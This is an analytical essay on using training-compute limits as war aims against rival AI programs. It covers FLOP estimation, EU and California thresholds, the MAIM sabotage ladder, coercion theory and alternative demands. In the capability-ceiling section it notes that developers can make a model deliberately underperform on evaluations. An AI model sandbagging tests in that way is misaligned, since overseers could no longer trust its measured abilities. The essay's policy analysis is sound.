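# Training-compute limits as declared war aims against AI programs

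## Training compute, compute limits and threats against AI programs

A state that attacks a rival's AI program, or threatens to, could offer to stop if the rival ends all training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of arithmetic on a chip, such as a single multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of these operations used to train it, and a compute limit is a cap on that number for any single run.

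Coercion means using threats or limited force to make another state choose to change its behaviour, and the target has to know what change would be enough. "Stop racing for superintelligence" doesn't specify that change, so two governments could argue for years about whether a program was still racing. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model leaves less to dispute. It is also a fairly narrow demand, since a country that accepted a limit of 10^26 operations could still train smaller models and run its existing ones.

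Compute is also the ingredient of AI that outsiders have the best chance of detecting and cutting off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and share. Chips are physical objects, and large training runs need thousands of them in one place, drawing a lot of power. A handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

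None of this shows that the offer could end a conflict. To do that, the two sides must be able to define the limit, and the limit must keep addressing the attacker's concern as the technology changes. The attacker must be able to verify and enforce compliance, and the target must believe that complying will stop the attacks.

### How to calculate training compute

During training, a model processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but popular models give many answers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that the compute used for inference over a model's lifetime can exceed its training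 compute by several orders of magnitude. Much of the same hardware can do both jobs, so having a large cluster (a set of chips working as a single system) does not by itself break a limit on training.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the standard way to estimate training compute from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

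Speed here is the chip's theoretical peak in operations per second (FLOP/s). For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, the peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit number format. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. The largest runs usually last two to four months.

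Take 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster of 1,000 chips reaches only 10^24 operations in the same 29 days, and would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues report a common view that training runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year, and at 40% utilisation a year-long run needs about 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26. So a limit at that level mostly concerns owners of thousands of chips. The owner of a few hundred cannot exceed it by accident or in secret, at least with chips of this generation.

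A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the machines. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, this rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. The hardware formula is consistent with the rule, since the 16,384 H100s Meta used would need about 67 days at 40% utilisation to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

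Erben and colleagues write that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two and that even a careful figure is an approximation. A coercing state would probably have to rely on the hardware method, because it might learn how many chips a rival has and how long they ran, while parameter and token counts are among the things developers guard most closely.

A demand in FLOP also has to specify which operations and which stages of training count. Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so the terms would have to say whether the less precise operations count in full. Published estimates often cover only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, and leave out later stages such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Negotiators could settle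 these details, but if they left them open, the target and an inspector could honestly reach different totals for the same model.

### What a given amount of compute buys

Counting operations is useful because models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute, data and parameters grow. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. The number of operations is thus a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

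Only the largest AI models used to reach 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that only two publicly available models had passed that level by April 2025, compared with about thirty above 10^25. Its median forecast was that 81 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses figures from The New York Times to put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27.

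Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A limit of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would therefore have stopped GPT-6 Astra but allowed several of its close competitors.

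### Compute thresholds in existing law

Governments have already written training-compute thresholds into law, though for a much milder purpose. The first was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on entering office. As of late 2026, two are in force, one in the European Union and one in California.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and critics have pressed it to do so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the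 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) described its obligations as current in July. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of these models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic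 risk* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers.

Neither law limits the size of model that anyone may train. A developer that passes 10^25 operations in Europe or 10^26 in California takes on duties but may continue training. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and apps that make fake nude images, but large training runs are not among them. The Commission has powers to enforce the Act's duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

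The difference matters if a state wants to use these numbers in an ultimatum. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some way of updating it. Mistakes in a filter are tolerable because a developer whose harmless model is caught only does some unnecessary paperwork, and regulators can still identify a dangerous model it misses by other means. If the same number were the condition for ending an attack, it alone would determine whether the attack continued, and a mistake could lead to bombing a harmless project or leaving a dangerous one alone. The laws show that officials and developers can work with a figure in FLOP, but they offer no evidence that a state would obey one under threat.

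### The MAIM proposal

The threat against AI programs comes from a different line of writing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) endangers its rivals whether it fails or succeeds. If it loses control of the system, everyone is at risk. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example by revealing where their submarines are. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and since every government can foresee this, none has much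 reason to try.

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival's developers are doing.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model, its training data or its chips so that training quietly goes wrong. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide the cause.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
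4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, which the three authors think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence costs far more than attack. No state can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though they think it needs upkeep. They want states to make the ladder common knowledge, build data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They suggest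 that AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only a verdict, keeping developers' secrets safe.

The paper's chapter on deterrence contains no figure in FLOP. The threat applies to "destabilizing" projects, and a state should expect an attack if any one of its rivals believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk. The paper lists defining escalation thresholds among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical answer. Critics object to the vagueness of the trigger and to the assumption that the attacks would work.

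MAIM is also mainly a theory of deterrence, in which a threat keeps a state from starting something. Offering to end strikes if a state stops its large training runs is compellence, a demand that the state halt what it is already doing. That demand needs a stopping point, which the paper does not supply. The three authors reject the idea of halting AI development by agreement once models show hazardous abilities, because they think armed forces want those abilities and nobody could check that the other side had stopped. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. A compute limit as a war aim would back such a halt with the force that they think it lacks.

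As of early December 2026, no government is known to have declared a compute limit as its condition for ending threats or attacks against an AI program. Researchers have proposed compute limits, mostly for treaties between willing states. AI companies are meanwhile discussing limits for themselves in units other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each developer would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

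## What makes a war aim limited and believable

The word compellence comes from Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which contrasts it with deterrence. A state that deters sets up a threat, as an army does when it lays a minefield, and can then wait indefinitely, because its opponent complies by doing nothing. A state that compels has to start hurting its opponent, for example with a blockade or a bombing campaign, and continue until the opponent acts.

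The same compute limit can therefore be a deterrent demand on one country and a compellent demand on another. A state that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP can obey by carrying on as before, but a state halfway through such a run has to stop it. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, makes a similar distinction, counting a threat as compellent only if it demands a material change. That rule excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border. Sechser also lists reasons scholars expect compellence to be harder than deterrence: the coercer must act first, giving in once may invite more demands, and open surrender is humiliating.

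### Why the demand needs a stopping point

A compellent threat usually shows only the direction in which the target should move, whereas a minefield shows which ground is forbidden. An order to "go back" leaves open how far. Schelling argues that the coercer has to settle where, how much and by when. Without a deadline the target can put off complying, and if the deadline is too short it cannot comply in time. The target also needs to know that compliance will be enough. An army told to retreat a mile has to believe that the enemy "won't then try again for a second mile". Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, that violence coerces only if the victim can avoid it by giving way, so a target that expects the same pain either way might as well defy the threat.

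A demand for a specific act is easier to meet than a demand for a result. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States wanted Soviet missiles removed from the island, which the Soviet Union knew how to do and could do quickly. When the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965, it wanted the Vietcong insurgency in the South to weaken, and Schelling suspects that neither government knew which steps would bring that about. A compute limit is closer to the Cuban demand because it specifies an act, and the extent required is obvious, since no runs above the limit are allowed.

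Timing is a harder problem, because a compute limit requires indefinite compliance and a bombing campaign can last only so long. Schelling points out that nobody can usefully bomb for six weeks and promise to stop after six months of good behaviour. He suggests demanding something that can be done quickly, and securing the rest with pledges, hostages or the ability to resume bombing. An attacker could stop its strikes once the target had shut down its largest training runs and admitted inspectors, while keeping its missiles ready in case training resumed.

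Precision also has a drawback. Schelling notes that a vague or private demand can be less embarrassing to obey, because outsiders cannot tell that the target gave in. If the limit of 10^26 is public, everyone can see a government submit to it. The coercer could state the limit privately, but then it would lose less face if it later broke its promise to stop.

### How an end state differs from other aims

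An end state is the condition that a government declares will end its use of force. Attacks on an AI program could have several other aims, some involving the same compute limit or the same targets.

| Aim | Example | When the force stops |
|---|---|---|
| End state | "Our strikes will stop once you end all training runs above 10^26 FLOP." | When the target complies |
| Red line | "We will strike if you start a run above 10^26 FLOP." | Left open |
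| Delay or damage | Hackers wreck a data centre's cooling system to set a program back a year. | When the attacker thinks it has done enough |
| Disarmament by brute force | Missiles destroy every data centre large enough for a frontier model. | When the target can no longer train one |
| Regime change | "We will fight until the government behind the program falls." | When that government falls |

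A red line and an end state are easy to confuse when they use the same figure, but a red line becomes an end state only when the coercer also states what the target must do next. Suppose a state bombs a data centre because a run there has passed 10^26 FLOP. The target knows why the bombing started, but it may not know whether to abandon the run, delete the half-trained model or give up the chips.

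Delay and brute force do not depend on the target's choice. Schelling observes that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best when a state holds it back. Yet the same strike can serve either purpose. In his example, some attacks on the Comanche people of North America aimed to change their behaviour and others to exterminate them, though the suffering might have looked much the same. Similarly, engineers in a burning data centre could not tell from the damage whether the attacker meant to coerce their side or to stop the program by force.

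Regime change does depend on the target, but a government will not normally concede that much. The political scientist Reid Pauly writes in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that "targets do not commit suicide for fear of death". A coercer may also announce a modest aim and pursue a larger one. Sechser's example is Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914, which Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would refuse so that they would have a reason for war. A government that received a compute limit as an ultimatum would have to consider whether the coercer also had a larger aim.

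### Five premises

A compute limit can work as a limited war aim only if five premises hold:

1. The two sides can define the limit. If they define it badly, a target might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then train it further with another 6 × 10^25, and call these two permitted runs. The coercer would count one forbidden run.
2. The limit goes on meeting the coercer's concern. This premise fails if the target obeys to the letter and still builds the system that the coercer feared, using less compute.
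3. The coercer can see compliance. Otherwise it might bomb a busy data centre that was only answering users' questions, or leave alone one where a forbidden run was under way.
4. The coercer can hold the target to the limit. It cannot if the target restarts training at a site that the coercer can find but not damage.
5. The target believes that coercion will end when it complies. A government without this belief might be able to comply and willing to pay the price, yet go on training because it expected strikes in any case.

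A problem with one premise can undermine another. A coercer whose concern grows beyond what the limit addresses has a reason to demand more, and the target can foresee this. A coercer that cannot verify compliance may keep striking out of suspicion, even if its promise was sincere. The fifth premise therefore requires more than the coercer's good faith.

### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise to stop

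In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The victims had no reason to doubt the threat, since their files were already locked. A week later only about 300 had paid. Some of the others probably had backups, but many doubted that payment would bring their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them.

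Pauly uses the attack to illustrate coercive assurance, the promise that a target which complies will not suffer the punishment anyway. He argues that coercers face an assurance dilemma, because the steps that make a threat more credible tend to make this promise less credible. The reason is easiest to see by writing out what a target gains by giving in:

gain from complying = (chance of strikes if it defies − chance of strikes if it complies) × damage from strikes

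Suppose a government expects strikes with 80% probability if it keeps training and 30% if it stops. Stopping lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. The coercer then moves more bombers into range and plants malware in the cooling systems of the government's data centres. The chance of strikes if the government keeps training rises to 90%. But the bombers and malware will still be there if it stops, so the chance of strikes in that case also rises, say to 60%. The threat is now more credible, but stopping lowers the risk by only 30 points.

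Some coercers are insincere and mean to attack whatever the target does. Pauly claims that even a sincere coercer can end up punishing a target that complied. He gives three reasons for targets to fear this and a remedy for each.

A state that bombs data centres over training runs might also want its rival to give up a territorial claim and release prisoners. If the bombing will continue until the rival meets all three demands, ending the training runs alone won't stop it. The state can avoid this problem by attaching a separate punishment to each demand, using strikes only over training compute and, for example, trade sanctions over the other disputes.

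A limited aim is harder to believe when several coercers can punish the target. Pauly gives the example of the British garrison at Fort William Henry in North America, which surrendered to a French general in 1757 on agreed terms. France's Native allies had not accepted those terms, and they attacked the British as they left. This weakness is inherent in the MAIM proposal, because any one rival may decide to attack, and satisfying one would not bind the rest. A coercer's own legislature can cause the same problem, as when the US Congress limited the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia in 2017. Pauly suggests winning over such spoilers, compensating them or keeping them out of the bargaining.

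A concession may also give the coercer new information. To show that it was keeping to a compute limit, a state might have to list its large clusters and past training runs. The coercer could learn that the program was bigger than it had thought, and raise its demands or add the new sites to its target list. Pauly advises the coercer to show the target what the coercer already knows, so that an admission reveals little that is new. For AI, this could mean handing over satellite images of data centres with estimates of their power use. But the target would then also learn which sites the coercer had missed.

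Pauly tests the theory mainly on pressure against the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, but he also applies it to two other crises. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. When Japan offered concessions in August, President Roosevelt added two conditions, and in November he made ten further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end, and they went to war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain the choices of such a militaristic government. On the Cuban missile crisis, he sides with a minority of historians who think Kennedy's pledge not to invade mattered more than his secret offer to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Russian archival records suggest that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was ready to settle for the pledge alone.

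Governments seem to give promises of this kind little thought. In US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, Pauly counts about thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. Professional soldiers may be especially reluctant to offer them. Biddle (2020) writes in *Coercion Theory* that many officers believe one fights an enemy rather than bargains with it, and dislike the idea that success depends on the enemy's cooperation.

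### How often coercion succeeds

Power is evidently not enough to make threats succeed, judging by the success rates Pauly collects. For threats by the United States, Blechman and Kaplan (1978) found a rate of 18%, George and Simons (1994) 29%, and Art (2003) 31%. In Sechser's data, states that made compellent threats against militarily weaker ones succeeded 36% of the time.

These figures are a poor guide to whether a particular demand will succeed, though. The studies define threats and success differently, which alone could change the success rate considerably. Sechser's dataset covers 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001, including bluffs and threats by leaders who may have meant to attack regardless. It excludes implied demands and threats between countries already at war, so an offer to stop bombing in return for a compute limit would not qualify. We also can't tell from a success rate why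 the other threats failed. Some targets may have doubted the promise to stop, and others may have doubted the threat or found the demand too large.

Threats against nuclear weapons programs are closer to the AI case, and they have a better record. Pauly finds that they won concessions in 15 of 21 attempts, or 71%. But he counts any concession, such as closing one facility or cancelling a purchase, whether or not it lasted. North Korea's concessions of 1994 count as a success, although they ended in 2003 and the country went on to test nuclear weapons. His count is therefore evidence that threatened states sometimes give up part of a prized program, but not that they stay within a limit.

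### Concessions that change the balance of power

Pauly's targets mainly fear that they will be punished even if they comply. A target may also fear that giving in now will leave it without the means to resist later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains such fears as a commitment problem, in which two states can see a deal that both prefer to war, but neither can trust the other to keep it because no higher authority can enforce it. He gives the example of two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so a deal between them can fail even if they understand each other.

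The problem is worst when the thing conceded is a source of strength. In a separate paper on bargaining, Fearon writes that a state that gives up territory may help its rival grow stronger and "demand yet more in the future". In 1938, for example, Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications to Germany along with the Sudetenland. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in cases like this, in preventive wars and in pre-emptive attacks.

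A concession can prevent a deal if it strengthens the coercer for a later war. Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 from the fighting. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives the coercer between 40 and 60. Now suppose the first concession raises the coercer's chance of winning a later war to 70%. War is then worth only 30 − 10 = 20 to the target, and the coercer can push it down to that level. A target that expects this may fight at once, while war is still worth 40 to it, even though a lasting split would have been better for both sides.

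A state that gives up large training runs while its rival continues them is in a similar position. Its models fall behind, and its cyber defences, weapons research and economy may fall behind too. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that AI makes commitment problems especially severe, because the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a related difficulty with American promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A country that would suffer serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once AI has made it far stronger.

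The terms of a compute limit can reduce the problem. A target that keeps its chips instead of surrendering them can restart training if the coercer breaks its word. It could not recover the lost months, so power would still shift, but by less. The shift would be even smaller if the coercer accepted the same limit. The coercer would then be offering an exchange as well as making a threat, and it would have to give up some of its own lead.

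Pauly expects promises between equally strong countries to be easier to believe, since each can punish the other for cheating. By that reasoning, promises between two leading AI powers should be easier to believe than those in most of the nuclear cases, where the coercer was much stronger than its target. This advantage lasts only while the two powers remain roughly equal, which gives the target another reason to care whether the limit binds both.

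### Promises do not have to be perfect

No target would give in to a threat if it had to be certain that doing so would spare it. Pauly describes every concession as a gamble, and argues that targets accept worse odds when the threatened punishment is more severe. In the earlier example, the government still faced a 30% chance of strikes after it stopped training, but stopping was worthwhile if the loss from it was less than half the damage that strikes would do. A promise can therefore work even if the target thinks the coercer may well break it, provided that defiance looks clearly worse.

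Even unenforced promises can help. Pauly cites laboratory experiments in which each of two players stood to gain by betraying the other. They cooperated most when breaking a promise carried a penalty, but they still cooperated more with unenforced promises than with none. This is weak evidence about war, because players in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

Pauly separates the fear that punishment will follow at once from the fear that the coercer will return years later, and thinks a bargain may survive the second fear but not the first. With a compute limit, the coercer could ease the first fear by visibly halting its strikes as soon as the largest training runs stopped. The second would be harder to ease, because any later change to the limit could look like another demand.

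Uncertainty about AI may also help. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one and whether it would use one against them. Each doubt reduces the reassurance they need. Rivals may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise has to hold only until the balance changes. A promise that is likely to last two years is therefore worth much more to a government that expects to catch up by then than to one that expects its rival to pull permanently ahead in that time.

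## Which limit a state could demand

A coercing state has to decide what to demand before it can promise to stop. A limit on training compute is one of several options. Its main advantage is that a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute a model will take, while nobody can reliably tell what the model will be able to do until it exists.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, make the fullest case for using training compute in law. It is a single number, and developers work it out in advance because large runs are expensive. On the paper's assumptions, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will pass a threshold. A government that meant to comply could therefore cancel a forbidden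 run before it started. Developers also can't easily get around a limit by using less compute, because with the same methods a smaller run produces a weaker model.

Large training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities. The group tracks these warehouses with satellite images and permit data. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. A year-long run of 10^26 operations needs about 8,000, so a limit of 10^26 operations roughly matches what outsiders can detect.

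The demand is also narrow, since it leaves the target its existing models and the chips that run them.

But all this makes a better case for a law than for a war aim, because compute is, in Heim and Koessler's words, a "very crude proxy" for risk. A state that demands a compute limit anyway needs to show that its other possible demands are worse.

### Five other demands

The table compares a compute limit with five alternatives.

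| Demand | How exactly a coercer could state it | When a breach would show | What the target would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | A number, plus rules for counting | During the run, or earlier if the cluster is visible | New models above the limit |
| Capability ceiling | Only through tests that both sides accept | After the model exists | New models with the forbidden abilities |
| Cap on cluster size | A speed, plus rules on networking | During construction | Large sites, whatever their use |
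| Cap on total chips | A number of chips of standard speed | As chips accumulate, if someone can count them | Computing power for all AI users |
| Halt to chip production | Very exactly | Soon after a plant restarts | Growth and replacements |
| Ban on research | Poorly | Perhaps never | Much of its AI science |

A capability ceiling, which might forbid any model that can automate AI research, would come closest to what the coercer fears. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit and settled for compute only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Under a capability ceiling, the coercer would therefore learn of a breach only after the target had the forbidden model.

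The tests would also be unreliable. Erben and colleagues point out that scores vary with how the questions are worded, that a test can't easily prove an ability absent, and that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. The target of a bombing campaign would have a strong reason to do this if the end of the bombing depended on the results. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

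A cap on cluster size is the most serious alternative to a limit on training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order offers a model, although it only required reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it applied to clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. If the rule were a ban, a breach would be visible during construction. But the ban would also cover large sites that only answer users' questions, and it would limit speed instead of total compute. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under the cap could still reach 10^26 operations in about a month and 10^27 in about ten months.

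A cap on a country's total number of AI chips would take far more from the target than a limit on training compute would. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so many of the chips removed would belong to others. The coercer would gain time. Scher and colleagues note that a country that keeps its chips could break an agreement and move quickly, whereas rebuilding the chips and their supply chain from nothing might take a decade or more. Keeping the chips would also protect the target if the coercer broke its promises.

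A halt to chip production would be simple to demand and fairly easy to monitor, because so few plants make advanced chips. But it would take effect slowly, since installed chips could keep training frontier models. The target state might also be unable to comply, because most AI chips come from Taiwan. Scher and colleagues use a production halt only as a fallback, for plants whose output inspectors can't track.

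A research ban is the vaguest of the five. Someone can test a new training method on a few chips, or work on it without any. Scher and colleagues still include a ban because better methods would otherwise let permitted training runs produce ever stronger models.

A compute limit is therefore less restrictive than most of the alternatives and easier to state than a capability ceiling, but a breach becomes apparent later than a breach of a cluster cap would. A coercing state could combine a compute limit with a rule on clusters, for example by requiring the target to register its larger clusters without forbidding them.

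### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues do combine them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty assumes a willing coalition led by the United States and China, so it is not an ultimatum, but a coercer could borrow its numbers:

- The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
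- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance and are open to monitoring.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Further training of a model that predates the treaty may use at most 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") has to be in a registered facility.

The cluster rule supports the training rules. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold unnoticed, but could reach the ban only with great difficulty. The draft also counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer can't halve its total by computing less precisely.

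The ban's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars.

MIRI defends the figure in a post on the forum LessWrong. It writes that "nobody knows how many FLOP you need to train an ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Scaling laws don't supply the answer, because researchers can't reliably infer a model's real-world abilities from its prediction error. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both change. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It adds that existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, and that better methods will get more capability from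 each operation by the time a treaty takes effect, perhaps one or two years after the proposal.

So the figure is a gamble, as MIRI acknowledges, that 10^24 operations are too few to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. One commenter on the post thinks 10^20 might be enough. A single H100 at full speed performs that many in a little over a day, and no government could enforce a limit at that level.

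In a treaty, not knowing how much training compute is dangerous is a fair argument for a low limit, since every party accepts the same sacrifice for the same protection. It is harder for a state to justify threatening force over a number it can't derive from evidence, and the target might suspect that the real purpose is to hold back its industry. The draft partly answers that suspicion by binding the United States and China equally. A state that imposed the draft's limits on others but exempted itself could not answer it that way.

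### Above, at or below the frontier

In late 2026 the largest training runs with public estimates used between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If a coercer set its limit at 10^28 FLOP and training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, the target would take about 17 months to reach the limit. Until then the demand would only have to deter the target from crossing the limit, and no government would have to give in publicly. But the coercer would have to tolerate models trained with up to ten times the compute of the largest of those runs. If 5 × 10^27 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, the limit would permit it.

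A limit of 10^27 operations would freeze the largest runs at roughly their present size. The target would keep its best models and could train as many more at that scale as it liked. It would also keep most of its research. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training finished models or serving users. The target would have plenty of capacity for smaller runs too. The largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A coercer that accepted this limit would still have to fear that the target's experiments would teach it to use 10^27 operations better.

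Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, the target could keep using its existing models but could not replace them with new ones of similar size. The coercer would have less to fear from permitted runs but more from hidden ones, because a thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a data centre that small. MIRI acknowledges in its post that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, but says it gave ease of monitoring little weight. A coercer could hardly do the same, because it may resume bombing a target that has complied if it can't rule out hidden runs.

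The limit that suits a coercing state depends on what it is trying to prevent. MIRI would prefer to stop only superintelligence rather than any advance on today's models. It recommends a limit below the frontier only because nobody knows how far above the frontier the danger begins. A state that mainly fears being overtaken could accept a limit at the frontier if its own models were as good as the target's, however far the frontier is from superintelligence.

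The burden of obeying a given limit also changes over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have affected only a few models in 2025 but could disrupt the whole industry by 2030.

### What counts as one run

A limit in FLOP needs rules about which computation to count, and GPT-5 shows how much can depend on those rules. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, including coding and search. A limit set between the two models' training compute would have allowed GPT-5 while banning GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable at those tasks.

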